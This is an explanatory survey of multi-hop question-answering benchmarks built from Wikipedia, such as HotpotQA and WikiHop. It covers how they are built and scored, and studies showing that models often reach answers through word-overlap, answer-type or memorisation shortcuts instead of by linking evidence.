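# Do Wikipedia-based question-answering benchmarks measure reasoning or retrieval?

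## What the benchmarks ask and what a score is taken to show

Question-answering benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to compare computer systems. Many of the best-known ones draw on Wikipedia, and their builders try to write questions that no single page can answer. A *multi-hop question* requires two or more linked facts, each usually from a different source, and each step is a *hop*. For example, to find out when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, a reader might learn from the band's page that he is Thom Yorke and then find the date on his own page. Yorke is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that links one fact to the next but isn't named in the question.

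Researchers commonly take a high score on such questions as a sign that a system can reason. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, call the task "a core testbed for machine reasoning" and treat three datasets as standard: HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2022). When an answer depends on two facts, a system that gives it seems to have combined them. Whether it did depends on whether it could have reached the answer another way, which in turn depends on how the system works and where the questions came from.

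### From question to answer

Most systems that take these tests today use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first searches a collection of texts and a language model then writes an answer with the results in front of it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and the passages that answer it lie close together. When a question arrived, a second network turned it into a vector too, and the system picked the few passages (five or ten during training) whose vectors matched it best. A language model then read the question together with a passage and produced the answer. With *x* for the question, *z* for a passage and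 *y* for the answer, one version of the system computes

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the search step's estimate that the passage is relevant. The second is the probability that the language model gives this answer after reading the passage. Either can raise the score, and the second also depends on what the model learned in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

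In this version the model reads each passage separately, so it cannot use one passage to interpret another. Later systems usually place several passages in a single prompt, which makes that possible. Ji and colleagues also distinguish systems that search once and then read from systems that alternate between searching and reading. An alternating system could search for Radiohead's singer, find Yorke's name, and use it in the next query.

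### Why Wikipedia

Benchmark builders chose Wikipedia largely for its links. A hyperlink usually marks a relation between two entities, and it leads to one specific page, which settles which of several people with the same name the text means. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used these links to find pairs of paragraphs that a two-hop question could connect. They also noticed that the first paragraph of an article tends to contain plenty of information one can sensibly ask about.

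Wikipedia's tables also contain links. For *HybridQA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020) collected 13,000 tables, with an average of 70 cells and 44 links, and attached the opening sentences of each linked page. They argue that the surrounding text mostly omits what a table records, which leaves room for questions that need both. A *cross-source question* is one whose evidence lies in different forms, such as a table and a paragraph. For *MultiModalQA*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021) also followed links from tables to add pictures. For example, an actor's filmography links to the pages of the films, which often have posters. Of their 57,713 images, all but 889 came from the pages of linked entities.

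Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy, alter and republish the text, provided they give credit and release their version under the same terms. This allows the HotpotQA website to offer a processed copy of the whole October 2017 encyclopedia for download, including links, so other groups can run their systems on the same text.

### Building HotpotQA

HotpotQA starts from a graph of Wikipedia in which article *a* is connected to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. In most such pairs, *b* can serve as a bridge entity, but some pairs are unsuitable. Many articles link to countries they have little in common with, and crowd workers struggled to ask meaningful questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. HotpotQA therefore limits bridge entities to hand-picked pages.

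Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw two paragraphs at a time. They wrote a question meant to require both, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that supported it. These sentences are the dataset's *gold evidence*, the term for any passages, table cells or images that a dataset's builders mark as needed for the answer. The pairing was essential because, in pilot studies, workers given arbitrary sets of paragraphs could seldom find a meaningful multi-hop question to ask.

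About three quarters of the tasks called for bridge questions. The rest called for comparison questions about two entities from the same list, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. The builders already saw a *shortcut* in the comparison questions, a way to reach the right answer while skipping at least one of the intended steps. For example, the page on Iron Maiden is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the United Kingdom. The builders therefore had workers write some comparisons as yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country, which requires both pages.

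Workers wrote 112,779 questions for HotpotQA, and the builders sorted them by difficulty. They put 18,089 questions in the training data because the workers who wrote them had mostly written questions that one paragraph could answer. They also put in 56,814 questions that a reading model of the time answered correctly and with confidence. The development and test questions come from the remainder, which HotpotQA calls "hard" because they were hard for a 2018 model.

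The builders also classified 100 of the development and test questions by hand. In 42 of them, the reader had to identify a bridge entity before the second step, and 27 were comparisons. In another 15, the reader had to find the one entity that fits several descriptions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". The builders judged that only six could be answered from a single paragraph, but Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, soon found that many more could.

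### How the scoring works

Two measures dominate, and both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier benchmark whose questions each concern a single Wikipedia paragraph. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, after a program has removed punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for word overlap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the formula in its compact form:

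$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring the article, the answer has four words and the reference has two, both of which appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, 2/4. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, 2/2. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is (2 × 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, while the exact-match score is zero. If a question has several references, the program uses the best score among them. It then averages the scores over all questions.

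F1 gives partial credit to correct answers that are too long, and sometimes to wrong ones. If the reference is "4 May 1970", the answer "4 May 1907" earns 0.67. Exact match gives no credit to a correct answer with extra words, which matters more now that language models tend to answer in whole sentences. Some recent work has moved to looser scoring. *Agents-K1* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference string, and separately asks another language model whether the two mean the same. The first rule would also accept a reply that lists several candidates, as long as one is right.

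In HotpotQA, a system can also list the sentences that support its answer, as a check on how it reached the answer. *Joint exact match* gives credit only when the answer and the list are both exactly right. The builders' baseline model scored 45.5% on answers alone and 12.0% jointly. Part of that drop comes from the measure, since people agree less about which sentences count as support than about the answer, and crowd workers reached only 52.3% jointly on a sample of the questions. Even a perfect list would not prove reasoning, because a model might have picked out each sentence separately without using one to understand the other.

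*Evidence recall* measures the search step as the share of gold evidence that the search returns. Some authors instead report the share of questions for which the search returns all the gold evidence. The two measures can differ widely on multi-hop questions. A search that always finds exactly one of the two gold paragraphs scores 50% on the first measure and zero on the second.

### Three ways to set the test

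In the *supplied-context setting*, the model receives a small fixed set of sources that includes the gold evidence. HotpotQA's version has ten paragraphs in shuffled order, two gold ones and eight *distractors* (added passages or images that the answer does not need). The builders found the distractors by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query. They used tf-idf, which ranks texts by the words and word pairs they share with the query and gives rare ones more weight. *Track, Rank, Crack*, a July 2026 paper on language agents, still uses this arrangement and runs its agents on all 7,405 development questions, with ten paragraphs for each.

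In the *open setting*, the system must find the evidence itself in a large collection. HotpotQA uses the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, which number more than five million. The builders gave the top ten search results to the model they had trained on the supplied paragraphs, and its F1 fell from 59.0 to 34.4. Only about 56% of the gold paragraphs were in those results, and the builders attributed the drop largely to the search. The scores by question type support this explanation. On the development questions, F1 for comparisons fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, since a comparison usually names both entities and the search can use those names. F1 for bridge questions, which leave one entity out, fell from 59.1 to 30.4.

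The size of the collection searched varies from paper to paper. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), an agent searches about five million paragraphs. In *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026), the systems search 9,811 passages, roughly one five-hundredth as many, pooled from the gold paragraphs and distractors of 1,000 questions. Scores from the two papers should not be compared as if the searches were equally hard.

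In a *closed-book test*, the model answers from memory, without any sources. Jenkins and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way on their 1,000 HotpotQA questions, and it scored an exact match of 39.5%. With one search of the pool beforehand, the same model reached 57.2%. The difference between the two scores does not measure the contribution of search, because the model may well have found some answers in the passages that it also knew, and a misleading passage can make it miss a question it would have got right from memory.

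### The Oberoi question

One question from HotpotQA's development set shows how these routes can lead to the same answer. It asks about the Oberoi family, which belongs to a "hotel company that has a head office in what city?" *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) prints the question with the two relevant sentences. One describes the Oberois as an Indian family famous for its involvement in hotels through The Oberoi Group. The other reads, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." The intended chain runs from the family to the group, which is the bridge entity, and then to Delhi.

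A system can answer the question without the first sentence. Nine of the thirteen words in the second sentence also occur in the question, so a program that looks for the closest match in wording will select it. The question asks for a city, and that sentence names only one. This kind of hint is called an *answer-type cue*. In the open setting, the same overlap in wording helps a word-matching search find the decisive sentence straight away. A large language model may have memorized where the Oberoi Group has its headquarters. In each case, the output is "Delhi", which gets a perfect exact-match score.

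The Radiohead question has the same weakness. Encyclopedia articles begin by identifying their subject, so the opening of Yorke's page gives both his date of birth and his role in the band. A reader who starts there doesn't need the page on Radiohead.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, point out that most work in the field reports answer accuracy without inspecting the intermediate steps. Authors then tend to credit a gain to better reasoning, when it may equally reflect better retrieval, memorization or task-specific tricks. A model can reach a right answer by linking the sources, searching well, using cues or recalling it from memory, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have had to remove a paragraph, most of the question or the sources themselves,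 for example, and measure how much of the score remains.

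## How wording and answer types give the answer away

The Oberoi question shares wording with the sentence that contains the answer, and it indicates what type of answer to look for. These are the two main hints that let a system answer a multi-hop question in a text benchmark without linking its sources.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example of word overlap from HotpotQA. The question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A program is meant to learn from Kasper's page that his father is Peter Schmeichel, then find the title "World's Best Goalkeeper" on Peter's page. But because the distractor paragraphs mention no other person with such a title, a program that looks for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" will find the answer without working out who Kasper's father is.

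Chen and Durrett show that the type of answer required can give the answer away in WikiHop, a dataset of more than 40,000 questions built from Wikipedia. Each question consists of an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the system picks the answer from a list. In a question about the employer of a person named Navarro, the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only organisation on the list that could be an employer. A system can get this right by knowing that employers are organisations, even if it knows nothing about Navarro.

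### Reading one sentence at a time

If a question really requires two sentences, a model that judges every sentence separately should fail to find the answer. Chen and Durrett built such models to estimate how many questions pass this test. Their simplest version turns the question and each sentence into vectors, *h<sub>q</sub>* and *h<sub>i</sub>*, and gives sentence *i* the score

$$S_i = h_i^{\top} W h_q$$

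where *W* is a grid of numbers that the model learns in training. The program picks the sentence with the highest score, and the choice counts as correct if that sentence contains the answer. The sentences compete for first place, but nothing in one sentence can change how the model reads another. A stronger version, based on a reading model called BiDAF, compares the question with each sentence word by word before scoring it.

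The stronger version found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions. Picking sentences at random would have succeeded about 5% and 7% of the time. On SQuAD's single-paragraph questions, the same model reached 88.0%. The multi-hop datasets are therefore harder for a model of this kind, but it still finds a sentence containing the answer for more than half of their questions.

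These figures are rough estimates. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett note that this could inflate the HotpotQA figure, although they consider such questions a minority. The scoring rule also counts any sentence containing the answer as correct, even if the answer appears there for an unrelated reason.

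### Answering without the passages

Chen and Durrett then removed the passages. Their "no context" model uses the same kind of formula to score each answer on the WikiHop list against the question alone. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that used the passages scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. The model may have learned which types of answer go with which relations, as in the Navarro example, or other regularities that the training and test questions share.

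Multiple choice strengthens the type cue because it shortens the list of candidates. When a system has to pick its answer from the text, almost any run of words is a candidate, and the text may contain several dates or cities. A list of ten options may contain only one date. The system can also rule out some options before reading the text.

To measure the effect, Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities, picked at random from the passages, to each correct answer. Random guessing would score 10%, but a model that wasn't given the passages scored 68.0%. Two models that read the passages scored only slightly higher, at 70.0% and 68.8%. Random alternatives are probably easier to rule out than carefully chosen ones, so the result exaggerates how well a model could do without the passages on a well-made multiple-choice test. Adding more options lowered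 all three scores, but the model without passages remained close to the others.

The answer format also affected what models learned. Chen and Durrett trained one of the reading models to find answers in the text and only then had it choose from the lists of candidate answers. Its score on the converted HotpotQA rose from 70.0% to 76.0%, which suggests that training on lists had taught it to match candidates to questions instead of reading the text. The change did not improve results on WikiHop.

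### The bonobo question

Min and colleagues tested a similar limit on the original HotpotQA, where systems have to produce the answer themselves. Their model uses BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns text into vectors. It reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it can't carry a name from one paragraph into another. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and an "empty" score that estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest empty score.

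The model nevertheless scored 67.08 F1 on the development questions. The best system in their comparison, from March 2019, had 69.76 on the hidden test questions. (In the open setting, the one-paragraph model scored only 38.40, largely because the search missed the paragraphs it needed.)

One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A reader is meant to learn first from the reserve's page that the animal is the bonobo, and then from the bonobo's page that its former name was the pygmy chimpanzee.

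The eight distractors describe five protected areas, a French village and two small islands. They briefly mention goats and tortoises, but the bonobo paragraph is the only one about an animal and the only one that gives a former name. A system that looks for an animal with a former name can pick that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

The distractors are weak because a word-matching search selected them, and this question contains the French phrase "Réserve Naturelle" but no animal's name. The search returned other reserves, mostly in French-speaking places. These make the first hop harder, since a reader has to pick out the right reserve, but not the second, which gives the answer.

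Min and colleagues also cut each question to five tokens (roughly five words), starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the animal nor the reserve. The one-paragraph model still scored 52.13 F1, more than three quarters of its score on the full questions. Most of the shortened questions no longer identify their subject, so the model must have relied heavily on the expected type of answer and on whatever stood out in the paragraphs.

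### People with one paragraph missing

People can use these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw the eight distractors and just one of the two gold paragraphs, the one that contained the answer. They scored 82.06, only about five points lower. Some of them may have already known the fact in the missing paragraph, which would make that paragraph look less necessary than it is.

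Min and colleagues wanted to know why one paragraph was so often enough to answer a bridge question, so they sorted another 100 of these questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. The examples below are reworded.

| Kind of question | Example | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27 |
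| Weak distractors | What government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | 35 |
| Redundant evidence | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
| Only one step to begin with | When did Poison's album *Shut Up, Make Love* come out? | 8 |

The remaining four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

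In the Hefferline example, the distractors include other universities, so the expected type of answer is not enough to identify the right one. In the *Kiss and Tell* example, a system can ignore the film because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post. Wikipedia as a whole covers many such actresses, so this question could require both steps if the other paragraphs were different. Changing the paragraphs would not make the Kaiser Ventures question require both steps, because the company had only one founder and a system does not need the description of him as an industrialist and shipbuilder.

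Min and colleagues found that 69 of the 100 questions had a one-step solution. HotpotQA's builders found six in their own sample, which also included comparison questions. The distractors account for much of the difference, but 34 of the 100 questions needed only one step regardless of what the other paragraphs contained.

Min and colleagues point out that a system could still get some of the 27 remaining questions right by guessing among the two or three candidates of the right type, but they did not measure how often this would work.

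### Documents that break the overlap cue

The evidence so far comes from models designed so that they can't link paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal tested whether a model that could read everything at once would still take the shortcut. They first checked 50 bridge questions by hand and found that a reader could answer 26 of them by matching a few keywords. Then they wrote a program that adds misleading documents to the supplied paragraphs.

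One example is a question about where the former employer of Indian singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. Warrier was a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services, which is based in Mumbai, the correct answer. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer from that keyword alone.

The program copies the paragraph about the company and replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", one of the ten words closest to it in a standard set of word vectors. It then replaces the company's name with a random page title from the dataset. The new paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with headquarters in Delhi. Mumbai is still the correct answer, since Warrier never worked for Valencia Street Circuit, but a system that skips the first hop now has two headquarters to choose from. In a sample of 50 altered questions, Jiang and Bansal found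 none in which the new documents contradicted the correct answer.

They replaced distractors with four such documents for each paragraph that contained the answer, and left the comparison questions unchanged. Their baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. When the baseline missed a question it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from an altered document 96.3% of the time. This is direct evidence that the model had relied on the shortcut for many of its correct answers.

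However, the drop can't be attributed to word overlap alone. Delhi is also a city, so the altered document also keeps a model from picking out the answer by its type. Even a model that does link its sources could make more mistakes when the right paragraph appears among four near-copies.

Jiang and Bansal then added altered examples to the training data. The same model recovered most of the loss, scoring 37.65% on the altered questions and 41.55% on the originals. When they also trained it to identify the supporting sentences, the two scores were almost equal, at 44.65% and 45.12%. A model could achieve this by learning to link paragraphs or to spot the altered ones, for example by ignoring any title that appears in only one document. To guard against this, Jiang and Bansal added, for each altered document, a real one that mentions the same title.

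Their method does not work for questions that a single paragraph answers in full. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and a single paragraph names Kent as the first-time director of *The Babadook* and lists its producers. Any rival document that matched the whole question would contradict the correct answer.

### A formula for word overlap

Checking questions by hand is slow, so Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, wrote a rule that a program can apply. Take the five words on either side of the answer in the passage and discard common words such as "the" and "in". Call the remaining set *S*, and let *O* be the words in *S* that also occur in the question. The rule flags a shortcut if

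$$|O| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|O|}{|S|} \ge 0.65$$

They chose these thresholds after labelling 40 examples by hand.

In the Oberoi example, the five words before "Delhi" are "with its head office in". Removing the common words leaves "head" and "office", which both occur in the question. If nothing followed "Delhi", the ratio would be 2/2 and the rule would flag the question. With two unrelated words after it, the ratio would fall to 2/4 and the rule would miss the question, even though the shortcut would work just as well.

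The rule flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a small subset of HotpotQA, well below the 26 out of 50 (52%) that Jiang and Bansal found by hand. A person also notices matching words further from the answer and matches between different forms of a word, such as "former" and "formerly".

In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rule flagged only 56 of 5,791 bridge questions, or 1%. The questions come from templates, which may explain why they rarely repeat the wording around the answer. A different weakness is that the dataset's answers often appear in a paragraph's first sentence. When Ho and colleagues added one unrelated sentence to every paragraph to disturb this pattern, the exact-match score of a model trained only to answer questions fell by about 13%.

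They did not attempt a similar count for answer types. As of 2023, they wrote, no dataset could prevent that shortcut.

### Questions without a shortcut

Comparison questions are the main exception to these findings. Min and colleagues sorted them with a set of rules and found that 45% require both paragraphs. An example is "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The one-paragraph model scored 54.46 F1 on these questions, hardly better than guessing, since there are usually two possible answers.

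Another 36% of comparison questions require both paragraphs only in some cases, depending on the facts. For example, if a question asks whether two things are both magazines and the first one isn't, one paragraph is enough. The model scored 56.16 on these questions. It did clearly better only on the 17% that can always be answered from one paragraph, scoring 70.54. Comparisons make up about a fifth of HotpotQA's development questions, which limits how far the results for bridge questions apply to the whole dataset.

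Comparison questions can be easy to guess even when they require two documents. *HopWeaver* (2025) generated multi-hop questions automatically and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on samples of 100 without any documents. GPT-4o answered 69% of the comparison questions correctly but only 29% of the bridge questions. With the gold documents, it reached 94% and 51%. The scores without documents reflect both guessing and facts learned in training.

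When a one-paragraph model answers a question correctly, this shows that the question can be answered in one step, but another model may still reach the same answer by linking both paragraphs. The one-paragraph model's 67.08 F1 therefore estimates how much a system could score without linking paragraphs, not how much of a stronger model's score comes from shortcuts.

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a HotpotQA question about how far the parish containing Shenley Hall is from central London. If a model sees only the paragraph with the distance and answers correctly, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model knew which village the house is in and reasoned from there, or copied the only distance it saw.

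Researchers therefore wrote out the intermediate answers to 967 four-hop questions for *Omanic* (2026). Even a model that uses every paragraph might treat each one separately. Researchers call this disconnected reasoning and test for it in other ways.

### Do newer language models use the same cues?

The models in the 2019 studies learned from thousands of questions in the same dataset, so they could pick up its particular patterns. Large language models usually answer with only instructions and a few examples. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested whether these models were also misled by Jiang and Bansal's documents in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They found no such effect on 2,000 of the altered questions. The F1 of Meta's Llama-2-70B was 53.9 on the originals and 54.6 with the altered documents, and the scores of two other models also stayed about the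 same.

This suggests that simple word matching had become less important, but the test may also have become too easy. For example, no other paragraph connects the singer to Valencia Street Circuit, so a model can filter out the altered document as irrelevant. A model that has memorized where Tata has its headquarters can also ignore the altered document.

Bhuiya and colleagues built complete false chains of paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The correct answer is Adam Dawes, whose *Highway Pursuit* is a remake of *Spy Hunter*. They added a paragraph about *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game by Atari, and another about its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", although the false chain fits everything in the question except the company name.

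When the ten paragraphs included two plausible but wrong chains, GPT-4's F1 on a sample of questions fell from 91.1 to 77.0, and GPT-3.5's fell from 78.5 to 43.1. The models followed links between paragraphs but did not always check every detail of the question against them. This failure differs from skipping the first hop, but it can also produce right answers for the wrong reasons when the paragraphs contain only one plausible chain.

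Since 2025, the clearest evidence on word overlap has come from tests that hide a fact in a long text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) argue in *NoLiMa* that most such tests reveal where the fact is through words it shares with the question. They found that about 81% of a question's words also appear in the text that answers it in the question-answering part of RULER, a popular long-text benchmark, compared with 7% in their own test.

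In one example from Modarressi and colleagues, the hidden sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the sentence have no words in common. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, and ten of the twelve models lost more than half of their short-text score at that length. Matching words made the task much easier when they pointed to the right sentence, but badly hurt accuracy when they pointed to a wrong one.

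The effect depends on the length of the text, and HotpotQA's is short. Its ten paragraphs of just under 100 words each total well under 2,000 tokens, a length at which GPT-4o still scored 98%. A lack of shared words may therefore lower strong models' scores only slightly when the text is supplied. The smaller GPT-4o mini had already fallen from 84.9% to 67.7% at 1,000 tokens.

A small model still shows the pattern in 2026. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the unmodified Qwen3-4B falls from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa as the text grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering task. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so word overlap does not explain the whole gap.

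*UNREAL* (2026) finds that distractors retrieved by a search lower NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, even when the right passage is always present. Retrieved passages tend to resemble the question in meaning, if not in wording, which makes them easier to mistake for the right passage.

Two other studies suggest that wording still matters to larger models, though neither used Wikipedia questions. *Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in two tests of causal reasoning. The average accuracy of nine frontier models fell by 29.6 percentage points on one test and 18.0 on the other, and all nine lost accuracy on both. Replacing nouns also removes knowledge that a model could legitimately use, so these drops do not measure shortcuts alone. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that shared words influence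 how language models represent texts at every layer, beyond what the texts' meaning would explain.

The NeoQA study comes closer to the multi-hop setting. Glockner and colleagues had a language model invent news events, people and organisations, so that no system could know the answers from training. They then removed the articles that contained one of the necessary facts, which made "unanswerable" the correct choice among seven options, but the models often picked another answer. Since memory can't supply the missing fact, a model that still picks the originally correct answer has guessed it from cues. The experiment does not show how often the same models rely on cues when all the evidence is available, and its answer list gives them more cues than HotpotQA does.

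## Testing whether a model links its sources

The one-paragraph model's 67 F1 on HotpotQA does not show what a model does when it reads all ten paragraphs together. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test that estimates how much of its score a given model could earn through *disconnected reasoning*, which means reaching the answer without using one piece of evidence to select or read another.

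Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India became independent that year. The intended solution uses the year from the first passage to identify the country in the second. But if India is the only country whose date of independence appears in the passages, a model can answer "India" and ignore the Cold War. If it also has to list its evidence, it can separately look for a passage that mentions the Cold War, and get both the answer and the list completely right.

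### The probe step by step

Take a question *Q* with two gold passages, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, in a supplied set of passages *C*. The test runs the model *M* twice, first without *f*<sub>1</sub> and then without *f*<sub>2</sub>. The model can't link the two passages in either run, because it never sees them together. Each run produces an answer and a confidence score *s*, and a program keeps the more confident answer. If this matches the reference answer *A*, the model can get the question right by disconnected reasoning:

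$$a_1 = M(Q,\, C \setminus \{f_1\}), \quad a_2 = M(Q,\, C \setminus \{f_2\}), \quad A = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

Suppose *f*<sub>1</sub> is the Cold War passage. A model that does not use this passage will answer "India" just as confidently without it. When the passage about India is removed instead, the model has no good candidate, so its confidence should be lower. The program therefore keeps "India" and counts the question as cheatable. A model that relies on the Cold War passage for the year should be less confident without it.

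The rule for combining the two runs has to be trivial, because a more complex rule might itself link the sources. For lists of evidence, the program merges the passages the model picked in each run and checks whether they are the two gold passages.

With more than two gold passages, there are several ways to split them. Let *F* be all the gold evidence and ⊕ the combining rule. The condition holds if

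$$M(Q,\, C \setminus F_1) \oplus M(Q,\, C \setminus F_2) = A$$

for at least one division of *F* into two non-empty parts, *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>. For *n* gold passages there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 such divisions, which makes three for three passages and seven for four. The test has to try them all because a model might link two of three facts and treat the third separately. Only the split that keeps the two linked facts together would reveal this. Trying more splits also gives a model more chances to be right by luck, which makes it harder to compare questions of different lengths.

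### What the probe found

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model they trained on HotpotQA. For each question, they took the lower of the model's F1 scores on the original and the probe, so that a question counted only if the model also did well on the full set of paragraphs. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 overall. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of these points, and the remaining 17.5 required both paragraphs.

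They also tested their own version of HotpotQA's 2018 baseline, which scored 60.2 F1. It got roughly as many points from linked reasoning as XLNet did, so most of XLNet's improvement came from better disconnected reasoning. When the models also had to identify the gold paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead, but only three of those points came from linked reasoning.

A model might do badly on the probe just because it has never seen a question with a gold paragraph missing. To allow for this, the researchers trained the models further on 1% or 5% of the altered questions, and the results barely changed. They also ran the probe on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its scores on the probe and on the original questions were nearly identical, as expected for a model that can't link paragraphs.

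XLNet could have scored the 54.4 points without linking the paragraphs, but it may have linked them when it had both and guessed when it didn't. The other 17.5 points don't prove sound reasoning, since the probe detects only one way of avoiding it.

A model that has memorized when the Cold War began can use the date to pick out India even after the Cold War passage is removed. The probe also counts this as disconnected reasoning, although the model has connected a memorized fact to a supplied one. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to such a model.

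The problem is more serious for large language models, which memorize far more. Bhuiya and colleagues removed the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity from 5,000 questions and tested Meta's Llama-2-13B on them. It still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on 4,174 ordinary questions. They concluded that the model was using shortcuts, but a model that had memorized the missing fact, or the answer itself, could produce the same result.

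### Noticing that evidence is missing

A model that links its sources should also detect when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues added a second test for this, with three versions of each question. Two versions each leave out one of the two gold paragraphs. The third keeps both but leaves out a distractor, so the model can't identify it by length. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough evidence. If it misjudges any of them, it scores zero for the question, so a model that always gives the same judgment scores zero. Otherwise, it gets the usual score for its answer to the version with both gold paragraphs.

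In the Cold War example, one distractor is about another war, which started in 1950. If the Cold War passage is missing, a model that picks its evidence piece by piece may use this one instead. A model that compares the dates will rule it out because 1950 doesn't fit with India's independence in 1947.

To find out how far a model could cheat this test, the researchers trained XLNet directly on the split evidence, so that it learned to do as well as possible by disconnected reasoning. It reached 59.8 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 40.7 on the sufficiency test. The sufficiency test is clearly harder to cheat, but a model that links nothing can still get a respectable score by learning to check for each of the two paragraphs separately.

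The drop would be misleading if a distractor could often replace the missing paragraph, because the evidence would then still be sufficient. Crowd workers examined 115 distractors and found only two that could. Combining the test with Jiang and Bansal's altered documents works better than using either alone. When models had to give both the answer and the supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning scored 47 F1 with the altered documents, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both. MuSiQue later used a similar idea, pairing questions with unanswerable versions.

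Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, point out that judging whether two paragraphs are sufficient is relatively easy. XLNet had reached 96.7 F1 at it. They worked with single sentences instead, and estimated how much a sentence *S* contributes by how far the model's confidence falls without it:

$$\Delta P_S = P(A \mid Q, D) - P(A \mid Q, D \setminus S)$$

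Here *D* is the passage. The researchers used these estimates to pick out the likely evidence for each question, and trained a model to be less confident when a passage contained the answer but not the rest of the evidence. This method avoids marking the evidence by hand, but some of the model's own mistakes end up in the training labels.

Large language models can decline to answer, so researchers now often test whether they do. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models still answered many questions correctly when the supplied text was insufficient, but often invented an answer when they should have declined. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with explicit instructions to abstain, using HotpotQA among other datasets. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which summarises the results, the instructions worked well when evidence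 was missing but not when it was misleading, with a plausible wrong answer replacing the right one in one passage.

### Asking for each step separately

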